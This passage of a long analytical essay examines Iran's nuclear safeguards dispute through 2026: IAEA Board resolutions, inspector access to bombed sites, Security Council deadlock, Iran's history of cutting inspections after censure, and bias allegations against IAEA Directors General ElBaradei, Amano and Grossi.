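Baghaei's argument fits the June 2026 resolution better. There the Board counted Iran's failure to account for its declared uranium, and to give access to it, among the ways Iran had not remedied its noncompliance. Some of that uranium was in places that Israel and the United States had bombed. In September the Board sent both resolutions to the Security Council. Iran has a much better answer to the new complaint about declared uranium than to the old one about undeclared uranium.

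Iran also objected that the Board had not acted by consensus. Baghaei correctly pointed out that about a third of the members had opposed the resolution or withheld support, but the Statute requires only a majority. The joint statement also criticized the sponsors' draft for not explicitly mentioning the attacks. This omission was significant, though it does not make the resolution invalid. Grossi had told the Board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter and the Agency's Statute. The Board makes it easier for Iran to call the process political when it demands access to a member's inspected facilities but ignores the bombing of them.

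Iran set out its position in an explanatory note after the vote. Grossi replied on 13 October 2026 that the resolutions of 2025 and 2026 did not reopen the matters covered by the 2015 assessment.

### Access to bombed sites

Before the war Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* cites an IAEA yardstick by which that would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The Agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of it is at one site, but has not been able to check. In early 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored such material, but inspectors cannot tell from images what the vehicles were doing.

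Iran told the Agency in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally unworkable and practically impossible. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said in September that safe access to the damaged sites was "materially impossible". Iran has counted 17 waves of strikes on its safeguarded sites, including one 350 metres from the reactor at the Bushehr power plant, according to Iran Daily's *US, Israel to blame for war crimes*. Iran wants guarantees against further attacks.

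In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the sponsors replied that safeguards "cannot be suspended under any circumstances". They acknowledged that safety concerns had affected inspections, but said the Agency saw "no current technical or nuclear safety reason" to stay away from the damaged facilities. The reply addresses collapsed tunnels and radiation better than the danger of another air raid. One of the four sponsoring governments was still at war with Iran and destroyed five Iranian oil tankers that week.

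Iran may have a defence under general international law. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, force majeure excuses a state when an event beyond its control makes it "materially impossible" to meet an obligation. Najafi used the same phrase. The defence covers only the obligations that the state cannot meet, and only for as long as it cannot meet them.

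This defence is strongest for the bombed sites during active fighting. A state can reasonably keep inspectors out of a building that may be hit again, and the Agency withdrew its own staff for the same reason. The defence is weaker for the quieter months. Iran accepted procedures for the damaged facilities in the Cairo agreement, less than three months after the first war, so access was evidently possible then.

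Iran has much less excuse for denying access to undamaged sites. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reported that Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that Iran was withholding information and access at facilities "that have been affected by military attacks and those that have not". Bushehr was the only exception. Earlier in the year the Agency had repeatedly announced inspections at the Tehran research reactor and the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory but did not get in. Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, without giving its exact location.

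Iran could tell the Agency in writing how much uranium had survived without letting anyone into a tunnel. It does have a serious reason to be reluctant to say where the uranium is. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to include the location of Iran's enriched uranium in his reports, which go to every Board member, including the United States. Iran would in effect be giving target information to a government that was threatening to bomb it. That is a reason to keep the locations confidential, perhaps by telling the inspectors but leaving the locations out of the reports. It does not explain why Iran withheld the quantities as well.

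Iranian leaders have also weakened the claim that access is impossible by describing it as negotiable, which implies that Iran can provide it. Pezeshkian told Fox News in September 2026 that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. In November the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said Iran would keep IAEA inspectors out of the damaged facilities until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met.

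Iran therefore deserves little blame for closing bombed sites while the strikes continued, but more for closing sites that had not been bombed and for giving no figures. The war also does not excuse its failure to explain the old uranium particles, because Iran would have needed documents and witnesses for that more than access to its enrichment plants. The Agency cannot verify the stock, but that does not prove Iran has diverted any of it, and neither the Board nor Grossi has claimed that it does.

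### The Security Council's response

In 2006 Russia and China supported the report on Iran and let the Council impose sanctions, but twenty years later they denied that it could discuss the subject at all. In June 2026, three months before the Board's report, they forced a vote on whether the Council could hold a meeting about Iran and lost by 11 to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. According to the UN summary, the Liberian delegate warned the Council against letting "procedural disagreement" become "a substitute for action".

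The Council met again on 10 September, the day after the Board's vote. Western members wanted the Council's sanctions committee to resume work in full. The Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, replied that his country would not allow sanctions to return "under any circumstances" (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026).

Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution to extend the mandate of the experts who investigate breaches of the sanctions. Press TV's *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council* (2026) dates the veto to 17 September. Snapback was designed to get around the veto, but extending the experts' mandate required a new resolution, which could be vetoed. In the Western view, the sanctions therefore remained in force, but without the panel that would normally check whether states obeyed them.

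The General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, said there that the United States would form its own panel and invite other countries to join, but he did not explain how it would work, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. He accused Iran of exporting weapons to Russia and said Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft. If that is true, the panel Russia vetoed might have examined Russia's own arms trade with Iran.

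On 25 October Trump asked in a television interview whether he should make a deal with Iran or "finish them off". Grossi briefed the Council on 27 October, after another procedural vote with the same result as in June. He asked Iran for immediate access and suggested returning to the Cairo agreement to handle the damaged sites. China blamed the deadlock on the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal and on the attacks, according to Báo Mới's *Hội đồng Bảo an LHQ tranh luận về chương trình hạt nhân*. Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, complained of a "double standard in which the aggressor is shielded with impunity", quoted in NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*.

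By mid-November, the Council had adopted no measure in response to the Board's report. Even without the vetoes, it is not clear what a measure would have added, because snapback had already restored the sanctions imposed from 2006 to 2010, at least for the states that recognise it.

Grossi's report of 13 November went to the Board and the Council. It contained no new information from Iran about nuclear material outside Bushehr, where inspectors had worked in September and October. Iran had written to him ten days earlier that Trump's public threats ruled out normal safeguards. On 17 November American aircraft struck a missile site on the Iranian island of Qeshm, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The next day Grossi told the Board that "gradual, technical steps" could still bring the inspectors back.

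## How Iran answered censure by cutting inspections

Iran began reducing inspectors' access 20 years before Grossi proposed "gradual, technical steps" in November 2026, so those steps would not restore all the access they once had. Iran made many of its cuts just after the Board or the Security Council censured it, and its officials often said the censure had left them no choice. If they were right, the Board made its inspectors' work harder almost every time it voted to censure Iran.

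### Two decades of cuts

The table also includes increases in enrichment, which Iran used to retaliate but which do not reduce monitoring. The last column covers only Iran's safeguards agreement, not the 2015 nuclear deal or Security Council resolutions.

| Date | What had just happened | Iran's response | Breach of the safeguards agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | The Board reported Iran to the Security Council | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol | No |
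| January 2007 | The Council imposed its first sanctions | Objected to 38 inspectors and refused 10 proposed replacements | No |
| March 2007 | The Council added sanctions | Suspended modified Code 3.1, the rule on reporting new plants early | Yes, according to the Agency |
| February 2021 | A law of December 2020, aimed at getting sanctions lifted, took effect | Ended the Protocol, modified Code 3.1 and all extra monitoring under the nuclear deal | Only over the Code |
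| June 2022 | Board resolution | Removed the cameras and other equipment installed under the deal | No |
| November 2022 | Board resolution | Began enriching uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow | No, but a later unannounced change there was |
| September 2023 | Western criticism at a Board meeting, without a resolution | Barred several experienced inspectors | No, unless it obstructs inspections |
| June to August 2024 | Board resolution | Installed eight more groups of advanced centrifuges at Fordow | No |
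| November 2024 | Board resolution | Announced that it would start up new advanced centrifuges | No |
| June 2025 | Noncompliance finding | Announced a new enrichment plant and newer centrifuges at Fordow | Probably, because it reported the plant late |
| July 2025 | Israeli and American attacks | Suspended cooperation by law | Yes |
| November 2025 | Board resolution | Terminated the Cairo agreement on inspections | Not in itself |

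### Voluntary measures and binding duties

Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the Protocol voluntarily until February 2006, and again from January 2016 to February 2021 under the nuclear deal. Each time it stopped, inspectors lost their wider access to undeclared places, but stopping did not breach Iran's safeguards agreement. Ending the deal's extra monitoring of centrifuge workshops, uranium ore concentrate and heavy water did not breach it either. Iran claimed that two paragraphs of the deal entitled it to stop keeping its commitments after the United States left.

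When Iran suspended modified Code 3.1 in 2007, it argued that its parliament had never ratified the rule. ElBaradei replied in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions* (2007) that Iran could not change or suspend such an arrangement alone, and Grossi later said the same. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010), James Acton regards these arrangements as contracts, while Dan Joyner doubts that they have any legal force. Acton has the better argument, because the safeguards agreement allows the two sides to change the arrangements without amending the agreement itself, which would make little sense if parliament had to ratify every change.

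A state may object to individual inspectors, but repeated refusals become a matter for the Board only if they impede inspections. After Iran objected to inspectors in January 2007, the Agency complained that it had less flexibility and used resources less efficiently, but not that it had missed inspections, according to its February 2007 report. Iran still accepted 122 inspectors in September 2025, just after it withdrew approval from two others who had taken pages of a design document from Fordow to Vienna. The Agency admitted that taking the pages was a mistake but thought withdrawing approval was unjustified.

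Enrichment to 60 per cent is lawful under the safeguards agreement if Iran declares it. But Iran must also report significant changes to a plant in advance, so that inspectors can adapt their methods. It failed to do so when it changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges enriching uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow, according to a confidential IAEA document reported by The Jerusalem Post.

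The law of July 2025 went much further than the earlier cuts, making all cooperation depend on a decision by Iran's Supreme National Security Council that certain conditions had been met. Iran stopped sending accounting reports and design information, and it kept inspectors out of every facility except the Bushehr power plant for weeks after the fighting ended. Iran is legally bound to provide these reports, information and access, and a state cannot use its own laws to excuse breaking an international agreement. Iran can claim that the attacks made some inspections impossible, but that does not justify the whole law.

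### Why a gap in the records is hard to repair

Inspectors count or measure an item once, then seal it or point a camera at it. On the next visit they check that nobody has broken the seal or moved the item. As long as this record is unbroken, they can rely on their earlier measurements instead of measuring everything again. The Agency calls this continuity of knowledge.

The problem is easiest to see with centrifuges. Suppose the Agency knew of N centrifuges when the record stopped, and Iran then made M more and scrapped S. The number it should have now is

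N + M − S

Inspectors can count the centrifuges that Iran shows them, but without camera records they have to rely on Iran's own books for the other figures they need to check that count. If Iran hid 500 machines and left them out of the books, the figures would still agree. Inspectors can look for contradictions in purchase records or interview workers, but they cannot go back and see what happened in the workshop.

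The monitoring record in Iran had gaps well before 2022. In February 2021 Iran agreed to leave the Agency's cameras running for three months but kept the recordings. Its atomic energy organisation said it would hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions and erase them otherwise. Iran and the Agency extended the arrangement by a month, and Iran then stopped answering Grossi's letters about it. Cameras that do not send their data to Vienna need servicing every three months under the Agency's standards, and that period ran out in late August.

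The worst loss was at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran said it had removed four cameras there after an incident in June 2021. When inspectors saw them in September, one was wrecked and another badly damaged. The wrecked camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021).

Inspectors had therefore been without the recordings for over a year when Iran removed the equipment in June 2022. After the removal, the gap could no longer be filled with a complete set of recordings. In the IAEA's September 2025 report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, Grossi wrote that the Agency would never be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and key centrifuge parts Iran had made, or of Iran's heavy water and ore concentrate.

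He did not say that the loss of knowledge about enriched uranium, which began with the June 2025 war, was permanent. Inspectors can weigh and sample a cylinder of uranium, and compare an enrichment plant's product with the depleted uranium left over. They also have a good starting figure, an estimated 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on the day the war began. But if they find less than that, they will have to work out whether the rest leaked, lies under rubble or went somewhere else. The Agency normally aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by November 2026 it had not done so in Iran for 17 months.

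The two gaps are worse together because a country with hidden centrifuges needs uranium to put in them, and uranium already at 60 per cent needs relatively little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Davenport (2025) wrote in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that some centrifuges had probably survived the bombing, possibly at a plant the Agency had never visited.

### The Cairo arrangement

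After the June 2025 war, Grossi and Iran spent two months negotiating how to resume inspections. On 14 August Iran proposed that the Agency request inspections of undamaged sites case by case. For bombed sites, Iran would send a report within a month of concluding the arrangement and then negotiate the next steps. Grossi replied the next day that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement. He was willing to adapt procedures to Iran's security concerns, but he wanted normal inspections at undamaged sites and special reports on the enriched uranium at bombed ones.

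The Cairo agreement of 9 September was closer to Grossi's position, and Iran agreed in it to provide the report on the bombed sites. Grossi wrote in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) that he considered its procedures consistent with the safeguards agreement. Iran could present the same procedures at home as a new arrangement that recognised the attacks.

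When Iran formally cancelled the agreement in November, Araghchi said the Board's new resolution had "disrupted the process of interactions and cooperation". But Iran had already called the agreement void after snapback. Davenport reports that eight days before the vote, the Agency wrote that Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement, although it had let inspectors into undamaged sites. The resolution gave Iran an occasion to cancel a deal that snapback had already largely ended. Iran still had the same duties after the cancellation, but no longer had an agreed way of carrying them out.

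### Which cuts did censure cause?

Iran's clearest response to a Board vote was its cut in inspections in February 2006. Two days before the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, Ali Larijani, who ran Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned ElBaradei in a letter that a law passed by parliament would leave Iran "no other choice" but to end its voluntary cooperation if it was reported (Larijani 2006, *IAEA Special Board of Governors Meeting*). President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad gave the order the day after the vote, according to Iran Watch's *Ahmadinejad* (2006). Such a law makes a threat more credible, but Iran had itself created the constraint it cited.

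Iran made its next cut in response to the Security Council rather than the Board. The day after the Council adopted resolution 1747, Iran announced that it was suspending modified Code 3.1, and a government spokesman said the resolution had "forced" it to act, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions*.

Iran's largest cut to inspections before the war, in February 2021, had little to do with either body. Iran began dropping its commitments under the nuclear deal on 8 May 2019, exactly a year after Trump announced that the United States was leaving. Assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led the AMAD Plan, on 27 November 2020. Five days later Iran's Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, approved the law that led to the February cuts. The law, titled "Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions and Protect Iranian Nation's Interests",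 began by ordering production of at least 120 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, according to NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*. The killing probably sped the law up, but sanctions explain its content. The Board had last adopted a resolution on Iran more than five months before the law was approved.

Iran seems to have started enriching uranium to 60 per cent in response to sabotage, though people often connect this step with the dispute in Vienna. It first enriched to that level on 17 April 2021, six days after an incident at the Natanz enrichment plant that it blamed on Israel.

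Iran has also attributed the suspension law of July 2025 to military attack. It cited safety concerns and the Agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). So by Iran's own account, the war rather than the noncompliance finding ended ordinary inspections.

Even when Iran blamed the Board for a step, it may have planned that step earlier. On 12 June 2025 it said it had "no choice but to respond" to the finding, as Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reported. That day it told the Agency that it "intends to establish" an enrichment plant at Isfahan. It also said the design information was ready for inspectors at the site, and they planned to visit the next morning. Iran could not have chosen and designed an enrichment plant in the hours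 after a vote. It had also declared its plan for the newer centrifuges at Fordow in November 2022. The finding may have affected when Iran announced these steps, but it probably wasn't why Iran had prepared them.

Iran removed the cameras in June 2022 and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow that November, each within a week of a Board resolution. These steps are harder to separate from the Board's votes. Iran might have taken them later anyway, as the talks to revive the nuclear deal were failing, but the resolutions at least brought them forward.

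### Does censure defeat itself?

Critics of the Board's resolutions can point out that governments can repeat their disapproval at the next meeting, but nobody can replace the missing years of centrifuge records. The November 2024 vote may also have lost the Board a concession. Days earlier, Iran had begun preparing to stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, but after the vote it increased production. The Board got a comprehensive report from Grossi, but Iran did not fully explain the uranium particles.

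Iran also cut inspectors' access when the Board held back. The Board adopted no resolution on Iran between June 2020 and June 2022, and in that time Iran ended most of the extra monitoring, raised its enrichment from 5 to 60 per cent and left the Agency's questions about the undeclared sites unanswered. American sanctions stayed in place throughout, so this period cannot fully show what restraint can achieve. It does show that the Board could not protect its inspectors' access just by declining to vote.

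If the Board backs down whenever a state threatens to cut voluntary access, it also gives states an incentive to grant that access, let inspectors come to depend on it, and then threaten to withdraw it to avoid a finding. The states with the most to hide would benefit most.

Iran mostly kept allowing the inspections required by its safeguards agreement after it was censured. There were exceptions, notably in 2007, when it kept inspectors away from the reactor it was building at Arak. But that spring it also accepted unannounced inspections at Natanz, and the first took place seven weeks after the Security Council had added sanctions. Inspectors were at Fordow on 10 June 2025 and at the pilot enrichment plant in Natanz on 11 June, the day before the noncompliance finding. Iran had not shut inspectors out of its enrichment plants in 19 years of resolutions and sanctions, but it did so after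 Israel and the United States bombed the plants.

The claim that censure backfires is therefore largely right about voluntary measures but largely wrong about binding ones. The Board could reasonably have postponed a vote in November 2024 in exchange for a freeze that inspectors could check. It had less reason to do so in return for general promises of cooperation. Its most productive resolution was probably the one in June 2020, after which Iran gave inspectors access to two specific sites within three months.

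Iran could still retaliate by leaving the NPT, which would end its safeguards agreement. Members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill on 20 September 2026, 11 days after the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. One of them, Hossein-Ali Haji Deligani, justified it by citing the enemy's "aggression" on "two occasions", according to *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* from Al-Ahed News, an outlet sympathetic to Iran. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reported that supporters of an earlier bill had also cited the attacks. In mid-November a senior member was still calling for withdrawal, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). The treaty lets a state leave over "extraordinary events" that jeopardise its supreme interests, and two bombing campaigns fit that description much better than the Board's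 vote does.

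## Directors General accused of bias: ElBaradei, Amano and Grossi

Iran has blamed Rafael Grossi personally, as well as the Board. After the June 2025 war the hardline newspaper Kayhan called for his execution, and some members of parliament welcomed the idea, according to 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper citing the German agency dpa. American officials thought an earlier Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, was shielding Iran, and critics of American policy thought his successor, Yukiya Amano, was doing Washington's bidding. A Director General does not vote on noncompliance findings, but he can influence them through what he tells the governments that do.

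### What the Director General controls

The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the General Conference's approval. Grossi's second term runs until 2 December 2027, according to the Russian news site Rambler. Article VII of the IAEA Statute places him under the Board's authority but forbids him and his staff to take instructions from anyone outside the Agency, including any government. He still depends on many governments for reappointment.

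The Director General decides which of the inspectors' results go into a report, how much detail to include and what words to use. ElBaradei, for example, used the phrase "obligation to comply" about Iran and Libya but not about South Korea. The Director General has less control over timing. He can bring a matter to the Board early or try to settle it quietly first, but the Board can set him a deadline, as it did for the report of May 2025. He appoints the Agency's staff, including the head of the inspectorate, and can speak freely in interviews.

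A Director General would find it hard to invent a result, because laboratories in several countries analyse the samples, the inspectors know what they found, and the accused state reads the report and can contest it. Any bias is more likely to show in what he leaves out or emphasises.

### ElBaradei and the United States

ElBaradei first angered the Bush administration over Iraq. In March 2003 he told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forged, and that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded anyway. That November he reported "no evidence" to date that Iran's undeclared work was linked to a weapons programme, which John Bolton called "impossible to believe". Bolton's objection to the wording had some merit, because Iran had hidden its centrifuge work for 18 years, and this was some evidence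 of a military purpose, though not proof.

In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the Bush administration had intercepted dozens of ElBaradei's phone calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for material to use against him. Three officials who had read the intercepts said they contained no evidence of misconduct. Others in the administration thought the calls showed him helping Iran through a diplomatic crisis. The United States opposed a third term for him, arguing that heads of UN agencies should serve only two, but it found no rival candidate and joined the consensus in his favour in June 2005.

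ElBaradei's November 2003 report weakens the charge that he was shielding Iran in those years. It listed every breach that the Board later cited when it found Iran in noncompliance, three months after his reappointment.

The complaint against ElBaradei is stronger for his last term. In 2007 he said publicly that events had overtaken the demand that Iran suspend enrichment, a demand the Security Council had made binding in 2006. Western governments protested, with some reason, because his job was to report whether Iran was obeying the demand, not to judge whether it still made sense.

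In 2009 Israeli and French officials accused ElBaradei of withholding evidence of Iran's weapons work from the Board. He called the allegation "politically motivated and totally baseless". That September, however, the Associated Press published extracts from an internal IAEA paper. In it, agency staff assessed that Iran knew enough to design a workable implosion bomb, an assessment ElBaradei had not given the Board.

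According to an opinion article on Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, ElBaradei explained in his memoir that he would not act on or publish certain documents from American and Israeli intelligence because the Agency could not establish whether they were authentic. He also believed that the two governments "wanted to create the impression that Iran presented an imminent threat". This was a reasonable fear after Iraq, and publishing a forgery would have given it the Agency's authority. But he could have given the Board his staff's assessment along with his doubts about the documents. Withholding the assessment because of how governments might use it was itself a political judgment.

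### Amano and the leaked cable

Amano, a Japanese diplomat, succeeded ElBaradei in December 2009. Two months earlier, American diplomats in Vienna had sent Washington an account of their talks with him, which WikiLeaks released in 2010. They wrote that he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", from senior appointments to the handling of Iran's alleged weapons programme.

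The cable is better evidence of what the diplomats expected than of what Amano had promised, because the phrase was theirs. In the same sentence they recorded his warning that he would have to make concessions to developing countries, which required him to be "fair-minded and independent". An incoming Director General might well reassure the Agency's largest contributor, and diplomats like to report success. Still, if the account is roughly accurate, Amano should not have discussed an open investigation with an interested government in the way he did.

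Critics thought Amano kept his side of the bargain in November 2011, when he published the annex on Iran's suspected weapons work. Robert Kelley, an American former IAEA inspector, objected that most of the material was old and that the evidence for work after 2004 was thin. This was a fair criticism of how current the annex made the threat look, but Amano had stated there that the Agency knew less about the later years.

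Amano's final assessment in 2015 does little to show whether he favored Washington. He contradicted Iran on several points, but the assessment also allowed the Board to close the file, which the Obama administration wanted. His reports under the next American president are better evidence that he did not. For a year after Donald Trump left the nuclear deal in May 2018, Amano kept reporting that Iran was staying within the deal's limits. This was inconvenient for Washington, and he could have made it less so by stressing the questions Iran had not answered.

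He also resisted Israel when Benjamin Netanyahu publicly urged him in September 2018 to inspect the warehouse at Turquzabad at once. Amano insisted that the Agency would decide for itself when and where to go. Inspectors took samples only the following February, after people had begun scraping the ground there, so the Agency may have lost evidence against Iran because of his independence.

### Grossi and the report of May 2025

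Iran's most serious charge against Grossi is that his comprehensive report of 31 May 2025 prepared the ground for the Israeli attack two weeks later. On 20 June Iran complained formally to the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council that he had undermined the Agency's impartiality. According to Common Dreams, Iran objected that he concentrated on its violations and did not mention that Israel's threats and use of force were illegal.

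The Common Dreams article goes further and accuses Grossi of reopening the investigation into Iran's past and scheduling the Board meeting to suit Israel's war plans. The record supports neither claim. The investigation began under Amano, before Grossi took office in December 2019. The Board itself had asked for the comprehensive report by spring 2025, and it considered the report at its regular June meeting.

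Four days after the bombing began, Grossi told CNN that the Agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. Esmaeil Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, replied that this came too late and that Grossi had obscured the truth in his report. But Grossi had already written in that report that there were "no credible indications" of a current secret programme.

Iran has a better case about Grossi's emphasis. The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026) reports that in the days before the war, Grossi repeatedly said he could not be sure that Iran's enrichment programme was entirely peaceful. That was true, but he had also seen no sign of a current secret programme, and his statement of that second point got its own CNN headline only after the bombing.

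Iran also says it has documents that prove the charge. In June 2025 it announced that its intelligence services had obtained a large collection of files from Israel. Iranian state media claimed that some showed Grossi coordinating with Israel, and that the Agency had passed on the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. No independent expert is known to have authenticated the files. Inspectors could test leads from the archive Israel took from Iran in 2018 by taking samples, but letters are harder to check. Israel is a member of the IAEA, so even genuine correspondence with its diplomats would prove little unless it showed Grossi accepting instructions or sharing confidential information.

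The complaint that Grossi stayed silent on the attacks is only partly true. Amir Saeid Iravani, Iran's ambassador to the UN, said that candidates for Secretary-General who had stayed silent on them were unfit for the post, according to ILNA's *Iran dismisses Rafael Grossi as unfit for UN chief role*. Grossi did tell the Board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter, but he stated this as a general principle and did not condemn Israel or the United States.

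He has treated Russia in much the same way. After he led a mission to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in 2022, the Agency's report did not identify who was shelling it. Russia, which occupied the plant and blamed Ukraine, called this the weakest part of the report. DPA's *IAEA chief Grossi bids for UN top job, vows pragmatism over preaching* (2026) describes Grossi as preferring sober diplomacy to finger-wagging. This is a sensible approach for an official who needs both sides to let his inspectors in. But declining to assign blame is easier to justify in Ukraine, where each side accused the other, than in Iran, where Israel and the United States announced their own strikes.

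### Running for Secretary-General

Argentina nominated Grossi for UN Secretary-General in late November 2025. He had already used a trip to Washington late that summer, made to brief officials on Iran, to promote his candidacy, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in UNN's *IAEA head Grossi wants to become UN Secretary-General and seeks Trump's support*. The Russian site Lenta.ru, citing the same report, adds that about a dozen senior diplomats and IAEA officials said his strategy depended on strong support from the Trump administration.

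It is unclear whether Grossi got American support. The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that Grossi would be a great improvement on António Guterres, whose term as UN Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026. Two Argentine newspapers, El Cronista and Ámbito, have described the White House as backing Grossi, though neither quotes Trump. Rennolds (2026), in *Trump's pick for the next UN Secretary General?*, reported in July that Trump wanted Gianni Infantino, the head of world football. By October the administration opposed all the declared candidates, according to a Politico story relayed by the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support*, an Associated Press dispatch carried by Boston 25 News, instead reported that American officials thought none of the candidates ideal but had not ruled out supporting one.

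A candidate needs at least nine of the 15 votes in the Security Council and no veto from any of its five permanent members. The Council first holds secret straw polls, in which each member can "encourage" or "discourage" a candidate. Since October the permanent members have used red ballots, so diplomats can count their votes separately but cannot tell which country cast each one.

| Poll in 2026 | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members against Grossi |
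|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 5 | 8 | Not known |
| Sixth (October) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 20 November | Not reported | Not reported | 3 |
| 30 November | 7 | 8 | 3 |

The November figures come from Reuters' *Two Veto-Wielding Powers Reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN Chief in Poll* (2026) and Wagenheim's *UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls* (2026). On 30 November the other two permanent members encouraged Grossi. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes, but two permanent members discouraged her as well. Grossi's chances looked poor, but Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reported that the Council had still not chosen anyone by 4 December.

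Some of the opposition may have nothing to do with Iran. El Cronista reports that China and Russia want a woman in the post and that the United Kingdom is reluctant because of Argentina's claim to the Falkland Islands. According to Infobae's *La tensión política entre Argentina y Reino Unido por Malvinas* (2026), Britain had been considering an abstention, which would have let Grossi's candidacy proceed, before Argentina's president announced sanctions on oil companies operating near the islands. If Britain is one of the three, it is blocking Grossi even though it has relied on his reports in every recent resolution against Iran.

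### Is there a conflict of interest?

Grossi stayed at the IAEA, but two of his rivals took leave from their jobs to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. Just Security reports that Grynspan temporarily left her post as head of the UN's trade and development body and that María Fernanda Espinosa took leave from an organisation promoting women leaders.

Grossi's critics can now cite one of his proposed appointments. Associated Press' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* reports that on 16 November 2026, four days before a straw poll, he sent the Board a note proposing a Russian official, Alexey Ferapontov, and an American as deputies. Ukraine has sanctioned Ferapontov over Russia's takeover of the Zaporizhzhia plant. In a letter to the Board, Greenpeace expressed concern about Russia's "possible leverage" over a Director General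 who needs its support. Grossi replied that a Russian had held the post before without public outcry, and that this was a "normal staffing issue", as quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *'Normal staffing issue'*.

The appointment looks fairly routine because a Russian had been deputy before, and three permanent members still discouraged Grossi in both polls after the note went out. But this doesn't rule out a favour, since Russia may have been one of the two that encouraged him, or may have taken the post and voted against him anyway.

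Grossi has a conflict of interest, whether or not it influences him, because he reports on disputes that matter a great deal to the five permanent members while asking those governments for a job. He could have avoided it by taking leave. No public evidence shows that it has changed a safeguards report. He issued the May 2025 report before he was a declared candidate, though he may already have been thinking about the post. The main point of his 2026 reports is that inspectors cannot get into Iran's facilities, which Iran does not deny.

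His candidacy also gives him no simple reason to favour the West. On Iran he has to satisfy the United States, Britain and France without losing the support of Russia and China, which reject the noncompliance finding. That might tempt him to be vague, but it does not explain well why he wrote a report so damaging to Iran.

### Comparing the three on similar facts

ElBaradei and Amano described much the same evidence on Iran within six months of each other, so comparing their reports is a better test of bias than counting accusations. In August 2009 ElBaradei wrote that the documents on Iran's alleged weapons work appeared "generally consistent" and were detailed enough that Iran had to address them, but that the Agency had limited means of authenticating them. In his first report on Iran, in February 2010, Amano called the information "broadly consistent and credible" and wrote that it raised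 concerns about possible "past or current undeclared activities" to develop a nuclear warhead for a missile.

In between, Iran had disclosed its secret enrichment plant at Fordow, which was a good reason to trust it less but gave no new information about warheads. The technical judgment had therefore changed only a little, but the warning had become much sharper, probably more because of differences between the two men than because of the evidence.

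Grossi had new evidence from the uranium samples, so his reports are harder to compare with his predecessors'. But his most controversial remark in June 2025, that he could not give assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful, was not new. ElBaradei had written for years that he could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Later discoveries allow a second check, on whether the claims were right:

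| Claim | What emerged later |
|---|---|
| ElBaradei, 2003: Iraq had not revived its nuclear weapons programme | Correct; American investigators found no revived programme after the invasion |
| ElBaradei, 2003: no evidence to date linked Iran's undeclared work to a weapons programme | Amano concluded in 2015 that Iran had made a coordinated weapons-related effort until the end of 2003 |
| Amano, 2011: the building Israel bombed in Syria was "very likely" a reactor | Strongly supported in 2026 by the fuel and cooling equipment |
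| Amano, 2011: Iran had run a structured weapons effort before the end of 2003 | Supported by the archive Israel took in 2018, which Iran calls fabricated |
| Amano, 2011: some of Iran's weapons-related work might still be going on | Amano found no credible indications of any after 2009 |
| Grossi, 2025: Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at three sites | No decisive new evidence; Iran still disputes it |
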